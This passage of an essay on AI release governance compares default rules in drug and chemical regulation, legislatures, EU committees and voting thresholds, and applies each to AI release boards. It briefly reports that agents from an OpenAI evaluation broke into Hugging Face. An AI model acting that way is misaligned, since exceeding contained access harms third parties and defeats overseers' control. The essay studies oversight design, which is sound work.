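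That last result makes it harder to blame haste, because the fastest reviews had the best record. Reviewers probably finish quickly when a drug is straightforward and run up to the deadline when it isn't. Drugs approved in the final weeks may therefore have been riskier from the start, and nobody can rule this out by comparing early approvals with late ones.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this problem by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. December accounts for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% in the other countries they studied, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rise at the end of each month and before big national holidays, with jumps in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South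 Korea. No law sets these deadlines. Cohen and his co-authors think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including more deaths. They didn't look more complex or novel than other drugs, and reviewers hadn't spent longer on them, so a tendency for hard cases to come last probably doesn't explain the difference. The surge was larger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs before December, and drugs approved in those Decembers had even more reported side effects. By a rough calculation, rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The study is based on reports of harm, which are more common for popular drugs, and it can't include patients who lived because a drug arrived sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, some of the haste could do good.

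These studies make it more likely than not that time pressure lowers the quality of approvals, though the size of the effect is uncertain and threefold is probably too high. Reviewers face this pressure even when missing a deadline doesn't trigger a release. The earlier comparison of losses assumed that they hurry only under release by default, which made holding by default look better than it should have.

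Deemed approval would probably make the pressure worse. Under the 1992 law, the FDA can be late with one drug in ten without missing its goal, so it can give a difficult drug more time. If that drug could be sold automatically once the deadline passed, the reviewer would have to approve it, reject it or let it through with the review unfinished. There is no good modern data on how drug reviewers would choose, because no major regulator automatically allows a drug to be sold when a review deadline passes.

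### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 favoured applicants even more than the 1938 drug law did. A company notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical and could start making it 90 days later unless the agency acted, though the EPA could extend the period to 180 days. The company didn't have to test the chemical first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. Without such data, EPA reviewers often had to guess a chemical's dangers from its resemblance to others.

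Congress reversed the default in 2016. The EPA must now make a formal finding about the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. The agency still has 90 days, and must refund the company's fee if it misses that deadline through its own fault, but the company has to wait for the finding even then.

The delays have been severe. In February 2023 the GAO reported that, of the reviews the EPA completed from 2017 through 2022, it typically finished less than 10% within 90 days. A January 2025 GAO report examined how the EPA manages the programme and what manufacturers think of it. The EPA had blamed a lack of staff and money. Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that the auditors sided with the manufacturers and faulted the agency for having no standard review process. Both explanations could be true, since a badly organised office gets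 less done with the staff it has.

The figures don't establish that the EPA slowed down because missing a deadline no longer cleared a chemical automatically. The EPA's workload grew when the default changed. Before 2016, a reviewer who saw no problem with a chemical could let the 90 days run out without writing anything, but now every chemical needs a written finding, including the harmless ones. We also can't compare the share of missed reviews before and after the change, which the choice of default depends on, because under the old law a notice that the EPA had examined and found acceptable looked the same as one that nobody had opened.

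A long hold on new chemicals can harm safety as well as sales. According to a statement from a 2026 House hearing, which the law firm Bergeson & Campbell posted, the delays slow the replacement of older substances by safer ones. This argument is plausible for a new solvent that would replace a toxic one, but much weaker for a chemical with no such use. Reviewers can't tell which kind of chemical they have until they look at the notice, so one reasonable response is to sort the notices early and review the likely replacements first.

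The House draft of January 2026 takes up that idea. According to Hill Heat (2026), it would tell the EPA to make its best efforts to prioritize reduced-risk chemicals and those needed in domestic supply chains for critical materials. To find that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, the agency would have to consider how likely the harm is, given the uses the manufacturer has identified. Borst (2026), in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, adds that the draft would make it harder for the agency to ask for more time. The Senate published its own draft on 26 February. Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) describes it as narrower because it focuses on new chemicals and leaves the rules for existing ones largely unchanged.

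Both drafts would renew the EPA's power to charge fees, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The House version would extend it by 10 years and the Senate version by 20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Shortening the deadline without renewing the fees would be the worst combination, because the agency would have less time and fewer people.

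Environmental groups called the Senate draft "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*). In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, 2026, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*). The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers (Aidala, 2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). Since Republicans wrote the drafts and Democrats were sceptical of them from the start, the new Congress is unlikely to pass either in its present form.

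### Restarting, pausing and extending the clock

Most of these regulators have had some way to change the deadline after a review has begun. The rules for changing it matter as much as the default, because a deadline does little to constrain a reviewer who can always move it.

| Method | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from zero when the file is incomplete | The FDA under the 1938 act | A reviewer can hold a product forever without refusing it |
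| Start the clock late | Since 2012 the FDA's ten months for most new drugs begin only after a 60-day check of the file | The published period understates the real wait |
| Add a fixed extension | The FDA can add three months if the company sends major new data during the review | The company may hold back useful data to avoid the delay |
| Pause by agreement | A company can suspend the EPA's 90 days while it answers questions | The company may feel that it can't say no |
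| Begin a new round after a refusal | The FDA lists the defects, and the company's new submission gets a target of two or six months | An overworked reviewer can refuse just to meet the date |
| Cancel the application | A company that misses an EU deadline for answering questions about a trial loses its application | A small company may lose its place over a minor delay |

Kelsey's method was the most powerful of these, and it worked because she was right about the application. A reviewer who wanted to favour a competitor could have used the same method. A fixed extension is safer. The European trial rules, for example, allow up to 31 extra days for questions, so the company knows the maximum delay to the assessment. The rules also put pressure on the company to reply, because it loses its application if it doesn't.

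Whether a pause by agreement is fair depends on what the agency can do if the company refuses. A chemical company that refuses to suspend the clock may receive an order restricting its product, so it will usually agree. Pauses also make lateness hard to measure. If an agency stops the clock at day 85 and restarts it six months later, it can report a 90-day review to Congress even though the company waited nine months. An accurate statistic would give the total time from submission to decision and the number of days each side used.

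Refusals raise a similar problem. Carpenter and his co-authors left rejected drugs out of their sample, partly because a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company at little risk to the FDA's reputation. A reviewer can therefore meet a deadline by asking for another study, and a table of deadlines met won't show whether that was the right decision.

### Applying this to AI releases

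Some of this should apply to an AI release board, whose members also have files to read and a deadline to meet. A board with a 30-day window should expect to make many of its decisions on days 28 to 30, and should worry about those it makes just before Christmas. Cohen and his co-authors suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some products from busy periods a second review before final clearance. A developer could easily adopt either, particularly if several models are due before the same conference or holiday.

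A government that introduces hold by default should also expect a backlog like the EPA's. Requiring a written finding for every release increases the workload at once, while hiring and training reviewers takes years. Far fewer companies build frontier models than make chemicals, so the queue would be shorter, but each review would probably be harder.

The numbers from these cases can't be applied to AI. Peltzman's figures mostly reflect the cost of proving that drugs work, so no one can infer from them how many AI products a hold would prevent. The deadline studies don't show how often a hurried AI reviewer would approve an unsafe model. An FDA reviewer can ask for a controlled trial with an agreed measure of success, and extra months then produce an answer. Many of the risks that worry AI reviewers have no agreed test, so more time might bring only more uncertainty. These cases also come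 from government agencies. A company's own board faces commercial pressure that the FDA doesn't, and it can hire more reviewers without asking Congress.

A limited preview of an AI model resembles a drug trial but can harm people who have never heard of the test, whereas patients in a trial have consented to take the drug. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an evaluation inside OpenAI, which should have been more contained than any preview. Letting a preview begin because overseers have not responded is therefore reasonable only if the developer has shown that it can confine the model and shut it off.

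AI regulators will also get their evidence too late if they wait for it as drug regulators have. Among the medicines in the study by Downing and colleagues that had safety problems, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. By the time a pattern of bad approvals showed up in the statistics, the models would be obsolete, and the reviewers would have applied the same rule to all their successors. Judging whether an AI release rule has the right default will require information that arrives within weeks, such as incident reports and repeat reviews of models already approved.

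## What legislatures do when inaction has a fixed result

Voters and legislatures often work under rules that set what happens if they don't reach a decision. When Oregon's voters refused a school budget, the district was limited to a smaller amount set by an old formula. A British minister's regulation stays law if nobody in Parliament objects to it. Political scientists have studied such rules for decades. Much of their work concerns decisions that people make on time, because a known fallback affects what they propose and accept well before any deadline.

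### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the standard model. An official proposes a budget, which voters can accept or refuse but can't amend. If most refuse, a fallback budget set by law applies, and the official can't change it. The official wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps from a sincere belief in the service. Each voter has a preferred budget and likes others less the further they are from it.

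Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 5 and dislikes spending too much as much as spending too little. If the fallback is 0, refusing leaves this voter 5 short, so any offer up to 10 is at least as good, and the official asks for 10. If the fallback is 4, refusing leaves the voter only 1 short, so nothing above 6 will pass. In general, if the voter wants m and the fallback q is lower, the largest offer that passes is 2m − q. If the fallback is 5 or more, no budget larger than the fallback can pass.

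The exact figures depend on the voter minding both errors equally, but even without that assumption, a lower fallback never leads to a smaller approved budget in the model. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, since that removes the threat of having no service at all. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the condition of the old one.

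The official has power because no one else can make a proposal. If a rival could put 5 on the ballot, 5 would beat both 10 and 0. The basic model also assumes that everyone votes, that only one vote is held and that the official knows what voters want. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

### School budgets in Oregon

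Oregon was a good place to test the model because each school district's fallback depended on a tax base from 1916, which the law increased by 6% a year. No current official had chosen the fallback, and in many districts it was too low to keep the schools open.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied budget votes in 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools faced a real threat of closure when the fallback dropped below about $211 per student. After adjusting for differences such as income, they found that officials in districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3% higher than officials in districts just above it. This fits the model, though the effect is much smaller than in the example with 5 and 10.

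Voters refused some offers, approving 69 budgets at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Most officials changed their requests little after losing. Of the 42 who had to ask again, 16 proposed the same budget, three asked for slightly more and only ten cut their request by over 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure came nearer, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their minds. Schools in some Oregon districts had closed for months.

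Voters also seem to have thought the fallback was worse than it was. The districts received state aid averaging about $229 per student whatever the voters decided, but Ladha and colleagues found that people voted as if the aid didn't exist. If they had known about it, almost none of the districts would have looked likely to close. An AI developer could gain in the same way by exaggerating the harm a refusal would do, for example telling its board that a short delay would lose the whole market.

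A later change in Oregon's law gives stronger evidence, because it altered the fallback directly. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as the year before, without adjustment for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used that change to retest the model and found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

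Officials don't always push this hard. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York and found that large districts behaved more like the model's spending maximisers, while small ones proposed spending closer to what the middle voter wanted. Perhaps voters in a small district can more easily find out what the superintendent is doing, or punish one who overreaches.

### A developer's offer to its board

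A developer proposing safeguards is in a similar position, except that it usually wants fewer of them than its overseers do. For example, on a scale of restriction from 0 (an unrestricted release) to 10 (no release), the developer might want 1 while the deciding member of its board wants 7. That member dislikes a package that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. The board can accept or refuse the developer's package but can't write its own.

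| If the board refuses the package | Restriction under the fallback | Packages the member would accept | What the developer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 0 | Anything from 0 to 10 | 1 |
| No release | 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 |
| Small hosted preview only | 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 |

When the fallback is unrestricted release, the member accepts a package of 1 because the alternative is 0. The file then contains a proper, on-time sign-off for almost exactly what the developer wanted, even though the default determined the outcome.

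The preview does better than the complete hold because a hold gives the board little leverage when the board itself dislikes holding. If the deciding member wanted 5 instead of 7, no release would be as bad for that member as unrestricted release, and the developer could get its package of 1 under either fallback. A company board watching a rival launch its own model might be in that position. The best fallback for the overseers is one they would be content with. They would do better still with the right to attach their own conditions, because the deciding member could then choose 7.

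Real safeguards don't fit on one scale, and a developer may misjudge its board, as the Oregon superintendents misjudged their voters. The developer may also be able to make further offers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a proposer who makes a series of offers, each of which becomes the new fallback if approved. If there are enough different policies to choose from, the proposer ends up with its favourite, whatever the initial fallback and even if the voters foresee this. Other models of repeated bargaining give the proposer less power, because voters learn to protect one another's gains.

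Staged release can work the way Ali and colleagues describe. Once the board has approved a preview, refusing the next step means keeping the preview, and the developer can design its next request with that in mind. The board could guard against this by letting each approval expire, so that the developer has to ask again from the original starting point.

### British regulations

British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, under powers Parliament has given them. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* explains that about three-quarters of these instruments usually follow the negative procedure. The minister normally signs the instrument first, and it stands unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords votes it down, usually within 40 days. The other quarter follow the affirmative procedure, which normally requires both Houses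 to approve the instrument. Parliament can hardly ever amend an instrument under either procedure, so members face the same take-it-or-leave-it choice as Oregon's voters.

Parliament almost never rejects an instrument under the negative procedure. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, count six instruments already signed by ministers that MPs had rejected since Parliament passed the governing law in 1946. Four of the rejections were in 1951, and the last was in 1979. The Lords annulled an instrument in 2000, the only case in the official records up to 2002 (Hansard, 2002), and haven't annulled one since.

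One reason is that the government controls the Commons timetable. An MP can propose a motion to annul an instrument, but ministers decide whether the House debates it. In the session from 2019 to 2021, ministers laid more than 800 such instruments and MPs debated eight, five of them after the 40 days had run out. MPs tried to challenge another five but got no debate. Fox and Fowler note that it is unclear whether a vote after the 40 days would legally oblige ministers to revoke anything. A release board could have the same trouble using a right to object if its chief executive sets the agenda.

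The affirmative procedure, which requires Parliament's approval, has produced hardly more refusals than the negative procedure. The Commons last refused an affirmative instrument in 1978, and the Lords in 2015. Most governments have a majority in the Commons and will win whether the vote is to approve or to reject. A committee of 16 to 18 MPs, usually without special expertise, normally debates an affirmative instrument for at most 90 minutes. The two procedures cover different kinds of law, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that requiring approval does little when the proposer controls the people who approve.

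The Lords are more independent, but they may hold back for a different reason, which is fear of losing their veto. After they refused to approve a government measure in 2015, ministers responded with a review of their powers, which considered and rejected removing the Lords from the process altogether. A speaker in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill* said that the Labour opposition then stopped supporting motions to block instruments. In February 2026, such a motion against regulations on interference with national infrastructure lost by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). Other overseers may avoid using a veto for the same reason, so a release rule should make it hard for management to abolish a board's veto after the board has used it.

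Britain also has an emergency procedure that combines the two defaults. A minister's instrument takes effect at once but usually lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 or 40 days. Ministers made coronavirus lockdown rules this way. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for an urgent release to defenders after a cyberattack, if it kept the weights private and could still withdraw the model.

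### Arms sales and federal rules in the United States

The US president has to notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days before they go ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. No such resolution had stopped a sale by the end of 2025.

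Congress came close to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed all three. So even overseers who object in time and by a majority may fail if the proposer can overrule them.

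The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies a similar procedure to federal agency rules. An agency sends each new rule to Congress, and the rule takes effect unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Congressional Review Act* describes a fast track that makes such a resolution easier to pass in the Senate. A successful resolution also bars the agency from issuing a "substantially similar" rule, so a mistaken objection is hard to correct.

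By 11 December 2025 Congress had used the act to repeal 42 rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. That is a tiny share of the total, since agencies issue thousands of rules a year. One repeal came in 2001, 16 in Trump's first term, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Presidents had vetoed another 17 resolutions, 11 of them under Biden. The act works mainly when a new president is willing to sign repeals of the previous president's rules. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but resolutions against the Trump administration's own rules would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority.

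Republicans have also been extending the act to new kinds of decisions, as Brugger reports in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026). That has led to lawsuits over what counts as a rule. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* reports that a federal judge ruled against an attempt to make California's clean-air waivers subject to the act. AI developers and overseers could similarly disagree over whether a model update counts as a new release.

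The proposed REINS Act would reverse the default for major rules, broadly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Such a rule would take effect only if both chambers approved it within a set period and the president signed the resolution. Either chamber could therefore block a rule by doing nothing, which under the present act lets the rule through. The House has passed versions of REINS several times since 2011, but none has become law.

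Supporters say elected members should answer for expensive rules. Opponents reply that Congress struggles to pass its own bills on time and that one chamber could block every major rule without debating any. Judging by the British figures, a governing party with firm control of both chambers would probably approve nearly everything. In the United States, the parties often share control, so the default would matter much more.

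Holding a rule by default isn't always cautious. A pollution limit has no effect while it is on hold. If an agency wrote an expensive rule requiring safety approval for AI models, a REINS Act could keep that rule from taking effect, and the models would be released without approval.

| Procedure | What stops a measure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| UK negative procedure | A vote in either House, usually within 40 days | Six rejections of signed instruments by the Commons since 1946, most recently in 1979; one by the Lords, in 2000 |
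| UK affirmative procedure | Either House declining to approve | Most recently 1978 in the Commons and 2015 in the Lords |
| US arms sales | A joint resolution that survives a veto | Never, up to the end of 2025 |
| Congressional Review Act | A joint resolution that the president signs, or that survives a veto | 42 rules by 11 December 2025 |
| REINS Act (proposal) | Either chamber failing to approve, or a veto that stands | Not law |

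### Whether proposers adjust in advance

These low counts might not mean that the overseers are weak, because a minister who expects opposition can change a regulation before Parliament sees it, or withdraw it. UK Parliament records an instrument that the government withdrew from both Houses in June 2026, before they had approved it. A count of rejections would leave out that withdrawal and any draft that never left the ministry.

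Arms sales provide good evidence of early adjustment. Before Reagan vetoed the 1986 resolution, he dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package, and without that concession he would probably have lost the override vote. The State Department also usually tells senior members of the foreign affairs committees about large sales before giving formal notice, and they can ask it to wait. This informal hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration gave formal notice of a sale to Israel despite a hold by Representative Gregory Meeks.

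Some adjustments change a proposal's timing but not its content. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) credits the Biden White House with managing the flow of rules so that Congress would disapprove fewer of them. Rules from the last months of a Congress are open to challenge in the next one, so finishing early protects them. This shows that agencies take the threat seriously, but issuing a rule earlier doesn't make it better.

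The Congressional Review Act also allows a rough test of the objection. If rejections are rare because agencies have already met Congress's concerns, they should stay fairly rare when control of the government changes. Instead, they jumped in 2017, when Trump signed 14 repeals in four months after only one in the previous two decades. Obama's agencies had presumably adjusted their rules to what he would accept, and they had little need to satisfy a hostile Congress because he could veto its resolutions. The jump shows that Congress's earlier silence was poor evidence of agreement, though it doesn't prove that the earlier rules were bad, since an incoming president's party may also reject rules for political reasons.

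The Oregon model shows why adjustment alone isn't reassuring. When the fallback is 0, the official lowers the proposed budget to 10 because 11 would fail, but the voter still gets twice the spending they wanted. Proposers adjust to what overseers will accept, which depends on the fallback and may be far from what overseers would choose.

We can therefore learn very little about an AI board's influence from how often it refuses a release. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested a delay only twice but held up models many more times by asking questions, so the formal count understates its influence. Comparing the developer's first proposal with the version the board approved would give better evidence. If the two are nearly always the same, requiring the board's approval probably isn't changing much, unless the developer settled the difficult points with board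 members beforehand.

### EU committees with no clear majority

The European Union has a procedure for overseers who vote but can't agree. For many detailed measures, the European Commission must first consult a committee of officials from the member states. The committee can support or oppose a measure only by a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Support lets the measure through and opposition blocks it. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the committee has given "no opinion".

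In sensitive areas such as health, the Commission can't adopt the measure at that point, but it can take it to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote under the same majority rule. If they again give no opinion, the Commission may adopt the measure on its own authority. Abstentions make this result more likely because they count toward neither majority.

The weedkiller glyphosate went through every stage in 2023. Its approval was due to expire on 15 December. National officials did not reach a qualified majority for or against renewal in October, and neither did the appeal committee in November. France and Germany, which together have about a third of the EU's population, abstained, so only a few other countries had to withhold support to put the required 65% of the population out of reach. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, with some conditions.

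The same thing has happened with genetically modified crops for years. Governments regularly fail to reach a qualified majority for or against a crop, and the Commission then authorises it, usually for import as food or animal feed. In a 2015 review, the Commission complained that this exception had become the normal procedure. Two years later it proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee, which would have made governments take sides more often, but the proposal stalled.

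Naming someone to decide after a deadlock ensures a decision, which a company can challenge in court. The decision also isn't arbitrary, because the Commission can base it on a scientific assessment from the EU's food safety agency. But the arrangement also lets a government abstain on an unpopular product, keep it on sale and leave the Commission to take the blame. Governments might vote more decisively if their abstentions led to a result they disliked.

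The bigger problem is that the Commission ends up deciding on its own proposal. When its overseers can't agree, it gets its way, much as the proposer does under release by default. The same happens in a company if the chief executive proposes a release and also decides whenever the board splits. Sending a deadlock to someone who had no part in the proposal would avoid this, although that person would need time to read the file.

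### Whether a painful fallback speeds decisions

When politicians miss the deadline for a budget, some American states have to shut down much of the government, while others keep spending under temporary arrangements. If a painful fallback makes people decide, states with shutdown rules should have fewer late budgets.

Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) tested this idea in *Overcoming Fiscal Gridlock*, using decades of state budgets. They found that politicians were more likely to finish on time when delay would hurt them, for example by causing a shutdown. *Late Budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen 2012) treats the negotiations as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and is harmed by waiting. About 23% of the state budgets it studied from 1988 to 2007 were late. Delays were more common when different parties shared power and when the state's finances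 had changed, especially for the worse.

This supports the earlier assumption that overseers respond to what happens if they miss a deadline, but not the 10% and 50% figures used to compare the two defaults. States also chose their own shutdown rules, so those with strict rules may have had more punctual politicians anyway. A painful fallback can also fail badly, as it did when the federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025 because each party expected the other to take the blame.

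A budget that passes on time may be a worse one. Oregon's threat of closed schools got budgets passed partly by making voters accept more spending than they wanted. A board may likewise approve a package quickly because it fears its fallback.

The consequences of delay also have to fall on the people causing it. A state shutdown embarrasses both the governor and the legislature, whereas holding back an AI model mostly hurts the developer and its customers. Penalizing reviewers for delay could hurry them without releasing an unexamined model. For example, they could have to explain missed deadlines in public or, as at the FDA, risk losing fees.

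## How many approvals to require and who may veto

When all five members of a release board vote, the approval threshold, not the default outcome, determines whether the release goes ahead. The threshold also determines what share of the board's mistakes are wrong releases rather than wrong holds.

Suppose each member objects to an unsafe system with probability 0.8 and to a safe one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. One member deciding alone would release 20% of unsafe systems and hold 10% of safe ones. If it takes m objections to hold a release and each member objects with probability x, the board releases the system with probability

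Σ C(5, j) xʲ(1 − x)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to j = m − 1

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j objectors from five members. If two objections hold the release, an unsafe system gets out when nobody objects (0.2⁵ = 0.00032) or when exactly one member does (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064). That adds up to 0.7%. For a safe system, the same two terms add up to 91.9%, so the board holds 8.1%.

The last column of the table uses the earlier loss figures: one system in fifty is unsafe, a wrong release does 10,000 units of harm, and a wrong hold lasts 60 days and loses one unit a day.

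| Approvals needed | Objections that hold the release | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems held | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 41% | 24.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 12.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 0.05% | 52.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 134.5 |

Requiring four approvals gives the smallest loss. Unanimity almost eliminates wrong releases, but it holds back two in five safe systems. A simple majority releases about one in seventeen unsafe systems.

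*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives a general condition for the best threshold, which amounts to measuring how strongly each possible vote indicates whether the system is safe. A three to two vote occurs for 7.3% of safe systems and 5.1% of unsafe ones, so it is only 1.4 times as likely with a safe system. A four to one vote is 51 times as likely with a safe one. With these loss figures, releasing every system unreviewed would do 3.4 times as much harm as holding every system, so the board should release only after a vote that is more than 3.4 times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. It should therefore release after a four to one vote but not after a three to two vote. A system that receives a three to two vote is still 98.6% likely to be safe, but the 1.4% chance of losing 10,000 units outweighs the harm from delay.

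A simple majority is the best rule in their model when members are equally likely to make either mistake and the two defaults would do equal harm, but neither is true of this board. If the other figures stay the same, a majority of three is best when a wrong release does between about 120 and 4,200 units of harm, four approvals are best from there up to about 151,000, and unanimity is best above that. A company could therefore reasonably require three approvals for a small hosted preview and all five for publishing the weights.

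Sah and Stiglitz also show that the number of approvals required should rise with the size of the committee, but more slowly. With the figures above, the best rule is four approvals on a board of five, five on a board of seven and six on a board of nine. A company that enlarged its board from five to nine and still let any two members hold a release would hold 23% of safe systems, up from 8%.

### When members make the same mistakes

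The usual argument for a larger board is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). If members judge independently and each is right more than half the time, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right. If each member spots 80% of unsafe systems, a majority vote catches 90% of them with three members, 94% with five and 99% with eleven.

The theorem reverses when members are usually wrong. Suppose a danger is so subtle that each member notices it only 40% of the time. A majority of five then catches it 32% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25%. If any one of five members can hold the release, the board catches it 92% of the time. This is probably the best statistical argument for a minority veto, since developers are most likely to have already fixed the dangers that most overseers would recognise.

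Independence is harder to get than competence. Five members who read the same summary by the developer's test team will tend to miss whatever the team missed. Suppose the members all vote as one person would in a quarter of cases and judge independently in the rest. Requiring unanimity then releases 5.0% of unsafe systems, more than 150 times as many as when votes are always independent. Letting any two members hold the release gives 5.5%. Unanimity no longer prevents many more wrong releases than the two-member rule, but it still holds 33% of safe systems, compared with 8.6% under that rule.

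Shared mistakes can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of safety than a split one. On this board, a five-to-nothing vote for release is 13 times as likely when the system is safe as when it is unsafe, while a four-to-one vote is 51 times as likely. The lone objection is reassuring because it shows that the members weren't just copying one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a similar rule in the Talmud, under which the accused went free if every judge voted to convict, on the reasoning that judges who had all found nothing to say for the defence had stopped looking.

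A board with this problem needs more varied evidence, which a higher threshold won't provide. One member could read the raw test logs while another commissions a separate evaluation. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts.

### Reviewing in sequence or in parallel

Overseers can review a release one after another instead of voting together. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes two ways to arrange two reviewers. In a hierarchy, the first reviewer and then the second must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it. If each reviewer approves with probability a, the hierarchy accepts a project with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − a)².

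If two members of the example board both had to approve each release, one after the other, they would release 81% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones. If either could approve a release alone, they would release 99% of safe systems and 36% of unsafe ones. The first arrangement, a hierarchy, always accepts fewer projects, good and bad, so it suits cases where releasing an unsafe system is a worse mistake than holding back a safe one.

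Sequential review can also save work, because nobody needs to read a file that an earlier reviewer has rejected. The saving is modest when most systems are safe. If all five members had to approve in turn, they would average about four reviews per system instead of five, and the developer would have to wait for each review in turn.

Reviewers may also behave differently once they know their place in the sequence. Sah and Stiglitz find that reviewers in a hierarchy should set a lower bar than reviewers who can each accept alone, because somebody else will check. This is sensible as long as each reviewer correctly judges how much the other will catch. If the first passes nearly everything because they assume the second will be careful, only the second is really reviewing the release.

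A developer can turn a strict board into a parallel system by resubmitting. If a majority rule releases 5.8% of unsafe systems and the board judges each submission afresh, a developer that submits an unchanged unsafe model up to three times has a 16% chance of getting it released. Sah and Stiglitz consider labelling rejected projects so that the next reviewer can apply a stricter test. A release board would do this by attaching the earlier objections to the new submission and requiring the developer to answer them.

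They also show that an approval rule can be rewritten as an equivalent veto rule. "Release if either reviewer approves" has the same result as "release unless both object", provided both respond. The two rules can give different results when a reviewer is absent or silent. They also need different communication, because a rule based on objections works only if each objection reaches whoever would otherwise release the system.

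### When any one of several developers can release

The last row of the error table, in which a single approval is enough, describes a situation where several developers have similar models and each can publish its own. One release then makes the capability available to everybody, however many other developers decided against it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. Each of N agents wants to act only if the action would benefit the world. Each estimates the action's true value with a random error, and the errors are independent. If p is now the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

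1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. This happens even though none of them is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for all, and the more agents there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be.

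One careful board can't prevent the release of an unsafe model that other companies also have. If five companies have the same unsafe model and each company's board requires four approvals, the chance that at least one releases it is 3.3%, compared with 0.7% for a single company. If the boards decide by simple majority, the chance that at least one of the five releases it is 26%. The five-company figures assume that the boards err independently. If the boards rely on the same public tests, several of them may miss the same danger.

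Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents share information, defer to the group or allow for the curse in their own reasoning. An agent taking the last approach assumes that its decision matters, which would mean that everyone else had judged the action harmful. It should therefore require a higher estimated value before acting. In the paper's example, where the true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two agents should act only if the action seems worth more than 0.54, and each of four only if it seems worth more than 1. The agents don't need to communicate, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act.

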